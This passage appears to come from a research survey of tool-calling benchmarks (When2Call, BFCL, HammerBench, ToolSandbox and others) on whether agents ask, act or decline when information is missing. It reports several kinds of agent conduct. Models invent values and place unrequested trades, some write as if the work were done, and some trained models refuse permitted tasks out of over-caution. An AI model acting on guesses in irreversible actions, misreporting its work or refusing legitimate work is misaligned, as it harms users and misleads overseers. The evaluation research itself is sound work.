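The groupings show only an association, because each agent's own behavior determined its group. An agent that has found both games and asks which one the user means is already close to the answer. One that keeps searching may be at a checkpoint where the evidence is harder to find, so it might have done badly even with a clue. Asking very probably helps, since the clue is designed to pick out the right candidate and every model did much better when it asked, but the 37-point advantage over quick guessing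 may overstate the benefit.

The finding that long searches did worse than quick guesses is much weaker. The difference is under five points, and it is reversed for MiniMax-M2.7. Tao and colleagues set the cut-off at three searches because that was the median for successful runs in which the agent asked no question, so at least half of those successes had to be in the quick group. If agents search longer when they are struggling, failures would be more common in the long-search group even if the extra searching did no harm.

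### What happens when agents have to ask

A better test of whether asking improves answers is to make agents ask more. Tao and colleagues did this with a prompt that warned agents to look out for ambiguity. Across ten models, the average number of clarifying questions per task rose from 0.55 to 1.05, and whole-question accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions as before and lost one point. Each good question could still help a lot despite the small average gain, because tasks contain 2.2 ambiguities on average and missing one can make the final answer wrong.

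*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) went further and required search agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. The test questions describe an obscure target in terms that also fit a famous one. For example, the Swiss sport Hornussen sounds like baseball until the agent learns that the players hit a plastic puck. A simulated user answers the agent's questions with only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

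On a subset of 50 questions, GPT-5 got at most 20% right when it could choose whether to ask, and it asked roughly two questions each time. When forced to ask more, it got 40% right. The difference is only ten questions, but it is good evidence that GPT-5 did worse because it asked too little. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 8% at best to 18%, and GPT-4o-mini did not improve at all. GPT-4o-mini was already asking more than GPT-5, but its questions were less useful, so forcing a model like that to ask more doesn't address the problem.

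Forcing a much newer model to ask a question also didn't improve its results. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser for simulated users, who restate a task in their own words and may leave parts out. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, the average share of task requirements it met fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

The likely reason is that missing information was seldom the main problem. Li and colleagues examined the runs in which nine models did worse on a user's wording than on the original instructions. In 59.9% of these runs, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because the user never mentioned a requirement. Agents asked 609 questions by choice, and just 24% of those sought a requirement that the user had left out. The compulsory question lowered GPT-6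 Astra's score from 0.583 to 0.472 on the original instructions for tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, because the simulated user answered with constraints that the instructions did not contain.

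## When2Call: choosing between calling, asking and declining

Prompting or forcing a model to ask more questions does not teach it when a question is the right response. Ross and colleagues built When2Call to measure that choice and to train models to make it better. Each item gives a model a request, usually with one or more tool descriptions, and offers four written responses. For the hotel tool, an item might use the request "Book me two nights in Lisbon", which lacks a check-in date:

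| Option | Written response |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | "Your two-night stay in Lisbon is booked." |
| Call a tool | A call to book_hotel with Lisbon, 9 January and two nights |
| Ask a follow-up question | "What date would you like to check in?" |
| Say it cannot be done | "I'm sorry, I can't book hotels." |

The correct response here is to ask the question. For other items it is to call a tool or decline, but never to answer directly, because Ross and colleagues kept only requests that need a tool. They used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to keep requests that need live information, databases or specialised software and to drop those a model could answer from its own knowledge, such as the specific heat capacity of water. A model that answers any of the remaining requests directly must therefore be making the answer up. This makes grading simple, but When2Call can't measure whether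 a model calls tools for things it already knows.

### How the items were built

When2Call takes its requests from a human-written part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write correct tool calls. When a request is left unchanged, the right response is a tool call.

For items where the right response is a question, a program picks one required parameter from the tool's schema. Mixtral then rewrites the request without that parameter's value and writes a question asking for it. Its instructions forbid phrases such as "a specific date", which would reveal that a value is missing. Ross and colleagues found that having the program choose the parameter, rather than having Mixtral infer from the schema what is required, made the items much more consistent.

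For the third kind of item, Mixtral writes a new request that none of the tools can handle. The request is on a similar subject, so a model can't spot the mismatch from the subject alone. In the paper's example, the model can look up student records, but the user wants grades.

The test has 1,295 items where the correct response is a tool call, 1,062 where it is a question and 1,295 where it is a refusal. There are fewer question items because the team left out tools with only one required parameter. Removing that parameter would leave what they call an "empty" question, such as "What is the current stock price?" People do ask such questions, though, and the weather requests in NoisyToolBench and FAIL-TaLMs are examples. When2Call instead tests requests that still contain other details, where a gap is probably harder to notice.

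The researchers checked 50 items of each synthetic type by hand. They found no faults in the requests with a missing value, but 9 of the 50 requests that no tool could handle had problems, such as vague wording or a partial answer that needed no tool. The results on asking are therefore based on cleaner items than the results on declining.

### Scoring four written responses

The model doesn't see the four options as a menu. The scoring software places each one after the request in turn and reads off the probability that the model gives to its text. Long texts tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies in another number below one, so the main accuracy measure adjusts for length:

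score = log P(response | request and tools) ÷ length of the response in bytes

The response with the highest score counts as the model's choice, and adjusting for length can change which response that is. Suppose a 40-byte question has a log-probability of −20 and a 90-byte call has −27. The question is more probable as a whole, but the call wins because it scores −0.30 per byte and the question scores −0.50.

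This method is fast, gives the same result every time and needs no second model as a judge. It also avoids a known weakness of ordinary multiple-choice tests, where the order of the options can affect the answer. But a model that ranks a written question above three written alternatives may not ask one unprompted, because its own most likely reply may be none of the four.

The method may also undercount guessing. When2Call takes its calls from the Berkeley data, so the call option probably still contains the value that Mixtral removed from the request. If that value was 9 January, a model that would have guessed 12 December might give the call a low probability, and the test would then count the model as preferring to ask.

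Developers of closed models often don't provide the probabilities this method needs, so the team tested these models separately, with 100 items of each kind. The models wrote their own replies, and GPT-4-Turbo sorted these into the four categories. GPT-4-Turbo scored 64.3%, GPT-4o 61.3% and GPT-4o-mini 54.2%. With 300 items, the difference between the first two could easily be chance. Any request for information counted as a question, even if the model asked for the wrong thing.

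### What models chose in 2025

The main comparison covered eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and xLAM families. Their length-adjusted accuracy ranged from 42.7% to 50.9%, compared with 35.5% for a model that always calls a tool. Accuracy did not rise steadily with model size. Qwen 2.5 scored 48.9% with 3 billion parameters, 50.9% with 7 billion and 49.2% with 72 billion. A good score on When2Call evidently doesn't require much skill with tools. In the paper's fuller results, the smallest Qwen, with half a billion parameters, had the highest score of any open model, 53.5%, but got only 22.9% of ordinary Berkeley calls right.

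Ross and colleagues also published tables of what some models chose for each kind of item. These tables match the paper's results without the length adjustment, so they don't add up exactly to the accuracies above.

| Model | Called when it should have asked | Asked when it should have | Asked when nothing was missing | Asked when no tool fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 4% | 0.4% | 9% |
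| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 60% | 16% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 64% | 13% | 46% |
| xLAM 7B | 31% | 60% | 30% | 44% |

Llama called a tool for 1,009 of the 1,062 requests with a missing value. The other three models usually chose to ask a question for these requests, but they also chose to ask for nearly half of the requests that no tool could handle. Only 43% of the smaller Qwen's questions, 47% of the larger Qwen's and 40% of xLAM's were for requests with a missing value. These percentages approximate question precision, but they depend on the mix of items in the test.

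Llama called tools too often, while Qwen and xLAM asked for missing information reasonably often but seldom declined. xLAM also asked for more information on almost a third of the requests that were already complete.

### Two ways to train the choice

Ross and colleagues then trained two small NVIDIA models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They built the training items by the same process as the test items, but from a different collection of requests, APIGen. They trained the baseline versions only on existing public tool-use data.

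The first method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce a target response. The team mixed 6,000 When2Call items into the baseline's training data, with the correct response as the target. The best mixture had about two examples of calling for every example of asking or declining.

The second method, reward-aware preference optimisation, starts from the finished baseline and uses pairs of responses to the same request. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model. The size of the gap that training aims for depends on a rating of how much better the preferred response is, whereas simpler methods use only the fact that it is better.

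In half of the pairs, the preferred response was the right one and the rejected response was one of the other three, chosen at random. For requests with a missing value, about a third of these pairs therefore had a question as the preferred response and a call as the rejected one. The other half of the pairs preserved the model's ability to use tools. Both responses were calls, but the rejected one lacked a required parameter, contained a wrong value or left out one of several necessary calls.

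The table below shows the results for the 8B model. The middle three columns show how often it made the right choice, and the last shows accuracy on ordinary calls in the Berkeley benchmark.

| Training | When2Call accuracy | Called (of 1,295) | Asked (of 1,062) | Declined (of 1,295) | Ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.1% | 1,261 | 288 | 218 | 62.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.2% | 1,143 | 752 | 520 | 57.5% |
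| Preference optimisation | 70.0% | 992 | 681 | 850 | 62.5% |

Both methods more than doubled the number of gaps the model asked about. Preference optimisation had the higher overall accuracy because it taught the model to decline. It did slightly worse than fine-tuning at asking, partly because the model declined 107 requests that needed only one more detail. A developer who cares mainly about missing values has little reason to prefer preference optimisation based on the When2Call score alone.

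The last column gives the stronger reason to use preference optimisation. Fine-tuning made the models too cautious, and the 4B model's score on ordinary calls fell 6.2 points, from 57.9% to 51.7%. With preference optimisation, the 4B model lost only 3.9 points and the 8B model lost nothing. Cruder training data, which paired tools with unrelated requests as examples of when not to call, also made the 4B model too cautious. It did better on When2Call but stopped making some calls it should have made.

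However, the 8B model also became more cautious, even though its Berkeley score held steady. On When2Call's complete requests, it chose the call 97% of the time at baseline but only 77% after preference optimisation. It chose a needless question on 148 of these requests and a refusal on 138. Since the complete requests come from the Berkeley set, one would expect its score there to fall as well. The published results don't show why it didn't. The model may have given up mostly on calls it would have got wrong anyway, or it may behave differently when it writes its own reply.

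Ross and colleagues suspected that scoring by probability was unfair to their trained models, which had learned particular ways of asking and declining. They cited as evidence the 8B model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the categories), which was 52.4 with written options but 66.1 when GPT-4-Turbo sorted the 8B model's own replies. These figures probably aren't comparable, because the 52.4 includes a zero for direct answers. Direct answers are never right, so even a perfect model would get only 75. The 66.1 probably leaves out that zero, since GPT-4-Turbo's own judged F1 of 64.6 is too high, given its accuracy, to include it. Without the zero, the 8B model's score with written options would be about 70, slightly above its judged score. The judged scores still suggest that a trained 8B model could match GPT-4-Turbo on this test.

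### Scores from 2026

The highest published scores have since risen to about 80%. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Its scoring differs from the 2025 set-up, so the rise is only approximate. Model size was still a poor predictor of score: Qwen3 with 235 billion weights scored 42.3%, while a version with 4 billion that reasons before answering scored 69.4%. Reasoning alone can't explain this, because the reasoning version with 8 billion weights scored only 45.2%.

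Zhou and colleagues also found a clearer case of over-caution. When they trained the 4B model on When2Call's training items using reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses that the model produces itself, its When2Call accuracy rose to 72.5%. On ToolSandbox, which tests longer tasks with tools, the model improved on tasks with insufficient information. But its overall score fell from 52.9% to 39.4% because it had also learned to hold back from tasks it should have completed.

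The researchers traced part of the problem to the model's confidence. Before training, the model was usually less certain of its wrong decisions than of its right ones, and plain reinforcement learning made that difference less clear. They changed the reward so that a right decision earned more when the model gave it a clearly higher probability than a wrong one. With this reward, the 4B model reached 80.8% on When2Call and 56.4% on ToolSandbox, so a model can learn when not to call without becoming over-cautious.

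Models that take spoken requests make similar mistakes. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted the 300-item version of When2Call into synthetic speech and scored only whether a model called a tool. Qwen3-Omni was right on 92.7% of the items that needed a call but on only 43.9% of the others. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%. Because the scoring treats questions and refusals alike, these results don't show how often the models asked.

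*To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on asking. The researchers had six small open models write their own replies to When2Call's complete requests and to those with a missing value, first without and then with this sentence in the prompt: "When the user's request lacks necessary details, ask before taking action." Each pair of results below is in that order.

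| Model | Called when nothing was missing | Asked when a value was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96% → 68% | 38% → 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96% → 68% | 38% → 79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 99% → 95% | 2% → 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% → 58% | 6% → 59% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 92% → 62% | 35% → 72% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92% → 36% | 42% → 87% |

By default, all of these models asked about fewer than half of the gaps. With the added sentence, they asked much more often, but five of the six then failed to call a tool for about 30% or more of the complete requests. Ministral 3 8B's overall accuracy fell.

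In NoisyToolBench, by contrast, a longer prompt barely changed the scores on clear requests, but asking a needless question did not lower a model's score. Shi and colleagues, however, scored only the first reply, so a model that asked a needless question failed the item.

Letting the model reason first worked better than the added sentence. When Shi and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3.5-4B, the only model they tested this on, it asked about 59% of the gaps instead of 36%, while its call rate on complete requests fell by less than a percentage point. None of these 2026 papers covers models as strong as the latest Claude and GPT releases.

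### Where the habit of calling comes from

Ross and colleagues attribute unwanted tool calls to popular public datasets. Of these, APIGen and Hermes contain no cases where information is missing or the right tool is absent. Only Glaive v2 includes such cases, and it doesn't label them separately.

In When2Call's training experiment, the 8B baseline preferred a call for 738 of the 1,062 requests with a missing value, and adding suitable training examples cut this to 284. Such examples can therefore correct the habit, but this doesn't show that their absence caused it. The training and test items also came from the same process, so the model may have learned some of Mixtral's phrasing as well as when not to call a tool. The researchers had expected models trained on data like APIGen to call tools almost every time, but in their tables only Llama did.

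Shi and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-4B with the version its developer released without post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The earlier version asked the user about 35.0% of the gaps and the finished version about 36.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Post-training therefore did not create this model's tendency to call tools when information is missing, and did little to remove it. The comparison doesn't show what in the earlier training caused this tendency.

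The researchers also looked for the tendency inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find some features that were more active before calls and others that were more active before questions. They then fitted this formula:

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

Here m is the average activity of the call features minus that of the question features, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. If only the balance between the two sets mattered, β₀ would be zero, and a model with equal activity in both would call half the time. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability of calling at equal activity was 89%. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that a model can detect that information is missing and still not ask for it.

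The exact figure deserves little weight because equal average activity is not a natural midpoint between two different sets of features, and the estimate depends on how the researchers train the autoencoder. For Ministral 3 8B, the estimate ranged from 43% to 91%.

Changing the activity directly was a better test. When Shi and colleagues shifted it far enough to cancel the estimated bias, Qwen3.5-9B asked for the missing information in 55% of incomplete requests, up from 38%, and still made calls on 92% of complete requests, down from 96%. The added sentence had produced more questions but reduced those calls far more. The shift left Gemma 3 4B almost unchanged and lowered Gemma 3 1B's overall accuracy.

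## The Berkeley leaderboard: a missing-parameter test with a scripted user

When2Call ends once the model has chosen its reply, so a model that asks for a value never receives it. The Berkeley leaderboard, which supplied When2Call's requests, also has a multi-turn part in which the user then gives the missing value. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe the leaderboard as the de facto standard for evaluating tool calls. The score in its "missing parameter" category hardly depends on whether a model asks for the value, although the category looks like a direct test of that.

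### Two hundred conversations in four versions

The multi-turn part simulates eight services: a file system, a messaging app, a social network, a ticket system, a stock-trading account, a travel agency, the controls of a car and a calculator. Together they offer 128 functions. Each conversation has several user messages, and for each message the benchmark stores a reference, the list of calls its designers expect. Each of the 200 conversations comes in four versions, which makes 800 tests.

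| Version | What the model faces |
|---|---|
| Base | Nothing is missing |
| Long context | Nothing is missing, but there is much more material to read |
| Missing function | For one turn, the model lacks a tool that the request needs |
| Missing parameter | One message leaves out a value that the request needs |

In the last two versions, the reference for the incomplete turn is empty because the model should not act yet. The next message supplies what was missing. The user is scripted, so the messages are fixed in advance and arrive in order whatever the model writes.

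Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, traced one missing-parameter conversation through ten models:

1. The user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 but does not name the company. The reference is empty.
2. The next message gives the symbol for Apple, AAPL. The reference places the order.
3. In the later turns, the reference looks up the order, cancels it and logs out.

GPT-5.4 asked which stock the user wanted, placed the order on the next turn and passed. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple without any basis and bought the shares straight away. When the next message named Apple, it had already bought the shares, so it made no call and failed, even though its guess was right. In another run, Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions, and it tried to buy a stock called "PROM", also without any basis. The simulator rejected the symbol, so the account did not change, and GPT-5.4 went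 on to pass.

### What the checker compares

After each user message, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. It then compares the files, orders, messages and other state of the two copies. It also checks that the results the model has obtained so far include every result the reference calls returned. If the reference contains a call and the model makes none, the turn fails at once. The whole conversation fails if any turn fails.

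The checker skips any turn whose reference is empty, so a question, a refusal and silence all score the same on that turn. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) independently noticed the skip in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*. In one of their examples, an agent invents the access token "my_token", receives the real one in the next message and passes.

The checker doesn't examine a guess on that turn either, but the guess can still make the model fail a later check. If a model buys shares in the wrong company, the extra order stays in the account and the next comparison should catch it. A guess leaves no such trace if the simulator rejects it or the call only looks something up. Lookups are common in this test. Liu and Han matched 183 missing-parameter conversations with their complete versions, and in 69 of them the call that needed the missing value would have changed nothing the user cared about.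 Nearly all of those calls were lookups, such as finding a zip code or a stock price.

According to Liu and Han, the benchmark's developers added a check of the withheld turn on 31 October 2024 and removed it eight days later, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. That is reasonable to measure, since assistants need to pick up details that arrive late, but a model can do it well without ever asking. The old check wouldn't have measured asking either, because, as the developers described it, it tested for an absence of output, which would not distinguish a question from silence.

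On any turn except the one with missing information, a model that asks a question usually fails the conversation. The scripted user can't reply, so the model's turn ends without a call, and the checker fails it because the reference answer includes one. This applies even to the next turn, when the user supplies the missing information. If the user says "Apple" and the model asks "Shall I buy 100 shares at $150?", the model fails, although many people would welcome that question before spending $15,000.

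### High scores without questions

*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, November 2026) audits the multi-turn part. Kovalenko and Redchych ran models through the standard test and counted the turns in which a model asked a question instead of making a call.

| Model | Missing-parameter score | Turns in which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 64.5% | 26 in this version, 0 in the other three |
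| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55.5% | 6 in the base version |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42.5% | 143 over all four versions |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5% | 260 over all four versions |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained specially for tool use, had the highest score and asked on at most 26 of the 200 withheld turns, or 13%. This count may be somewhat low, because Kovalenko and Redchych counted only replies with a question mark or an explicit request for confirmation, which would exclude a reply such as "I need the stock symbol."

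Zhao and colleagues used a different word-based detector and counted questions asked anywhere in the conversation. They found that xLAM asked in 19.5% of missing-parameter conversations and Qwen3-8B in 84.0%, yet Qwen3-8B passed only 36.0%. They also point out that if passing required a question, a model's score could not exceed the share of conversations in which it asked. xLAM's score is about 45 points above that share. The two figures come from different teams' runs, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that xLAM passed many of these conversations without asking.

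Some of xLAM's lead also came from calls that nobody had requested. Kovalenko and Redchych sorted the 128 functions by their effects and labelled 24 as destructive, meaning they delete data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. They then rescored the same runs. A conversation now failed if it contained any destructive call beyond those in the reference, or certain repeated writes. On the missing-parameter version, xLAM fell from 64.5% to 47.5%, while Sonnet fell from 55.5% to 49.0% and moved narrowly ahead. The new score still gives no credit for asking, but it penalizes some guesses that BFCL does not.

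Kovalenko and Redchych say that turns with an empty reference reward requests for information. Given how the checker works, it would be more accurate to say that those turns only allow such requests.

The same caution applies to other scores from this category. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RODS*, report 29% for GPT-4o and 27% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They also used reinforcement learning to raise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 15.5% to 44%, with a reward that compared states and results with the reference. The score doesn't show whether the trained model asks more often or just carries out the other turns better. In a summary for general readers, Patil and colleagues write that top models still struggle to decide when not to act. The missing-parameter score can't support that claim, though the leaderboard's separate tests with irrelevant tools could.

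### Scoring the withheld turn itself

BFCL already contains what is needed for a better measure, because every incomplete request also exists in a complete version. Liu and Han paired the two and recorded one thing about each: whether the model attempted a call that would change something, such as placing an order or writing a file. Lookups did not count. They kept 223 pairs in which the reference itself makes such a change, 107 with a missing value and 116 with a missing function, and defined:

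decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete turns on which the model acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back)

A model that always acts or never acts gets 100% on one half and 0% on the other, so it scores 50% overall. To do better, a model has to base its decision to act on whether the information is there.

| Model | BFCL score on the incomplete versions | Acted when complete | Held back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
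|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

Of the seven models Liu and Han scored, GPT-5.4 came sixth on BFCL's own measure and first on theirs. Its lead on their measure was small, and Qwen3.8-Max scored higher on the missing-value pairs alone, 82.2% to 81.8%, so the results are weak evidence that GPT-5.4 makes this decision best. They are stronger evidence that BFCL's ranking doesn't reflect the decision, since the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.11, though that figure is also based on only seven models.

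A model can hold back from making a call without asking for the missing information, for example by writing nothing, so Liu and Han had another language model read the replies. It judged that 86.5% asked for the missing information or reported that the function was unavailable, and that 5% wrote as if the work were done or the value known. Only 1.4% of the calls that models attempted on incomplete turns contained an empty value or an obvious placeholder such as "TBD". The rest nearly always had plausible values, which are harder for a user to spot.

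GPT-5.4's low BFCL score comes partly from caution on other turns. It made no call on 21 of the 223 complete requests. Instead, it asked for an order number or login details, declined to use a password the user had pasted into the message, or asked for approval before a purchase. Liu and Han count these as errors too, because the user had already given everything the task needed. That is fair when the model asks for an order number, but harsher when it asks for approval before spending the user's money.

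They also tested whether changing the prompt would affect the score by adding an instruction for GPT-5.4 to act immediately if it had enough information, and not to ask questions or refuse. Its missing-parameter score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, and the share of withheld turns on which it attempted a change doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%. Its decision accuracy barely changed because it also acted on more of the complete requests.

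In about 55% of the conversations that went from fail to pass, GPT-5.4 had originally asked for the missing value, received it and then gone silent on a later turn. The new instruction kept it going, so the higher score doesn't establish that guessing earned the extra points. The experiment does show that a developer could raise this score considerably with a prompt that makes the model guess more.

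Liu and Han told Gemma 4 31B to do the opposite and ask about anything missing before it changed anything. Attempts on the withheld turns of the missing-parameter version fell from 21.7% to 12.0%, and decision accuracy over all pairs rose by 4.5 points. But the missing-parameter score changed by only half a point, and the base score fell from 65.0% to 58.5%.

BFCL scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the tools. Zhu, Li and colleagues (*UniACE*, 2026) kept the benchmark's own success criteria but replaced that software with one they used for every benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored 61.4% on the whole multi-turn part, compared with 36.3% with the original software, so scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

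### When the scripted user can reply

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to remove the penalty for asking by letting the scripted user reply, up to twice per turn. If the model proposes a destructive action that is also in the reference, the user says yes. If it proposes only destructive actions that aren't in the reference, the user says no and repeats the request. If it asks any other clarifying question, the user repeats the request once. The user still doesn't reply on the turn where the value is withheld, since the next message will supply it.

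| Model | Replies received | Change in mean score over the four versions | Conversations gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 116 | +4.4 points | 84 / 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 122 | −0.4 | 71 / 74 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 3 | +0.9 | 11 / 4 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 0 | +0.1 | 9 / 9 |

Haiku was the only model with a clear gain, and the user's replies probably account for only about half of it. In the 101 conversations where the user replied at least once, Haiku gained 23 passes and lost 5. That net gain of 18 passes equals about 2.3 points over all 800 conversations. In the other 699, where the user never replied, Haiku gained 61 passes and lost 44, a difference within the variation between two runs of the same model.

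Models that rarely asked received almost no replies and did not measurably change. Qwen3-8B asked often but used the replies poorly. After 38 replies of "yes", it made the approved call 11 times and no call 15 times.

Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the gains to clarifying questions rather than requests for permission. Permission was rare, since a "yes" preceded only 3.8% of Haiku's destructive calls. But 63 of the 116 replies to Haiku were "yes", and neither a "yes" nor a repeated request can supply a missing value. Haiku's missing-parameter score rose by 7.5 points even though the user stayed silent on the turn with the missing parameter. The experiment therefore measures how much a model loses when nobody responds to its questions. Measuring how much a model gains by asking for missing information would require a simulated user who knows the answer.

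The audit also provides little evidence about the strongest models. Its open models had at most 8 billion parameters, and its $100 budget for commercial models covered only Haiku and some of the tests on the mid-sized Sonnet. The audit tested Sonnet with the replying user only in the base version, where it gained 2.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### HammerBench: leaving the slot empty

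A test can also check what information a model treats as known without letting it ask questions. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for phone assistants. The team, which is not the one behind NoisyToolBench, had logs of real use in which 76% of requests were shorter than ten tokens, so people evidently leave a lot out when they talk to their phones. The team used language models to write requests in this style for 1,063 tools modelled on popular apps, then checked them by program and partly by hand. The benchmark includes 3,240 incomplete requests.

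The model has to write a call at every turn, even when the user has given little information. Wang and colleagues refer to each of these calls as a snapshot. The prompt instructs the model to leave missing values empty and not to ask the user for them. Given "Share the traffic violation information in Portland", a correct call has "Portland" as the city and empty strings for the number plate, the time, the recipient and the means of sharing. Ordinary software can then compare the call with the schema, find the empty slots and trigger a question about them.

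The table shows accuracy on single requests, which requires the right function and parameter names, then the rate of invented parameters in longer conversations. For example, a model invents a parameter if it sets a limit of 10 results when the user said only "Help me find a mail".

| Model | Accuracy, complete requests | Accuracy, incomplete requests | Invented parameters, first turn | Invented parameters, last turn |
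|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 78.8% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.9% | 79.4% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.9% | 68.6% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 51.1% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 78.0% | 32.2% | 52.5% | 18.1% |

The two strongest models of that generation did as well on incomplete requests as on complete ones. Ministral 8B was nearly as accurate as they were on complete requests but scored 46 points lower on incomplete ones. Its errors were concentrated where values were missing, and it invented far fewer parameters by the last turn, when the user had supplied everything. An ordinary tool-call test with only complete requests would not have revealed this weakness.

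Turn-by-turn scoring can also show when a model starts to invent values. In one example, the model asks for a passenger's name and ID number, the user gives only the name, and the model fills in "123456789" as the ID. Wang and colleagues measured how far through a conversation each model got before its first error. When the model asked several questions and the user answered all of them, GPT-4o got through 73.2% of the turns on average, compared with 68.5% when the user answered only one. For ToolACE-8B, a small model built for tool use, the figure fell from 46.4% to 25.9%. A recent question about the ID number apparently made these models more likely to fill it in, even though the user hadn't answered.

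Both sides of these conversations are scripted, including the assistant's questions, so HammerBench can't show whether a model would ask questions unprompted or ask good ones. It may also underestimate how often models guess in ordinary use, because its prompt includes a warning against inventing values and allows an empty string instead. Developers can also allow empty strings, and there is some evidence that this helps. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to ask questions until it had every value, and another to write snapshots while software determined what was missing. In 100 new conversations graded by people, the copy that asked questions succeeded in 68% and the snapshot copy in 84%.

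### Which responses should count as correct

Liu and Han report that BFCL's own definition of the missing-parameter task expects the model to ask for clarification or otherwise reply in words, without calling a tool. *RealControlBench* (2026) enforces a similar rule. It keeps BFCL's checks and adds a language model to judge the withheld turn, where the model must ask for what is missing or clearly explain what the tools cannot do. Empty replies and premature calls fail. This covers the turn that BFCL's checks skip, but it can be too strict when a request only looks incomplete. Liu and Han read 114 missing-parameter pairs by hand and found seven in which nothing the model needed was missing. In most of these, the user had already stated the value elsewhere in the conversation, so the model was right to use it and had no need to ask.

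A more permissive grader could also accept a sensible default or a value inferred from the context. This would be fairer for requests like those seven, but someone has to decide what counts as sensible. If a user wants 100 shares but hasn't named the company, no default is sensible, yet a lenient grader might accept Apple because it is popular or because the next message happens to name it. A default should count only if the tool's description states it or the user would clearly accept it.

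The consequences of the call also matter. In the share purchase, Qwen3.8-Max made four lookups on the withheld turn and calculated that the order would use $15,000 of a $16,000 balance. It then wrote that it would not guess a symbol for a trade it couldn't reverse. A rule against any tool call would fail this response, which is arguably the best of the ten. Liu and Han's rule passes it, and *Critical-State RL* (2026), a study of training models on BFCL conversations, also describes the error in these turns as a premature call that changes something. But a rule that ignores lookups would also pass a model that guesses a city, looks up the distance and reports it as the answer.

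The fairest grader would therefore combine the two approaches. It would accept any value that the conversation or a stated default supports, and let the model look things up freely to find one. If the value still had no support, the model would have to ask before changing anything or presenting the result of a guess as fact. BFCL could add this grader without rewriting any conversations. The grader could recognise a good question, but the scripted user would still send the same next message whether the model had asked for the company, asked about the price or written nothing.

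## AppWorld-UL: tests in which a simulated user can answer

A simulated user can answer questions, unlike the Berkeley leaderboard's scripted user. Researchers usually use a second language model for this, giving it a goal and some facts and telling it to behave like a customer. They can then see whether the model being tested asks for a missing value and uses the answer. But the second model also makes mistakes, and may volunteer a fact too early, refuse to answer a fair question or make up an answer.

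### What ToolSandbox withholds

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind from Apple, had GPT-4o play the user in 1,032 scenarios with tools for messages, reminders, maps and the like. When GPT-4o was given only the user's goal, it made up information in 12.4% of conversations and failed to follow its instructions in 6.2%. Telling it what the user does and doesn't know, and showing it sample conversations, cut these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%. The combined rate stayed near 8% whether the model under test was GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the errors probably didn't favour any of the three.

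In the category called "insufficient information", Lu and colleagues withhold a tool that the task needs, although the name suggests that the request is missing a value. In their example, GPT-4 had to work out a time difference without a tool that gives the current time. It made up the current time, passed it to the tool that calculates differences, and scored zero. A real user could have told it the date, but the researchers treat the task as impossible.

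Requests that are ambiguous or leave out a detail belong to another category, "multiple user turn". GPT-4o scored 74.7 out of 100 in this category, compared with 84.2 when the first message contained all the necessary information. The score is based on key steps, such as sending a message to the right number, so asking a question raises the score only if it leads to one of those steps, and asking a needless question does not lower it.

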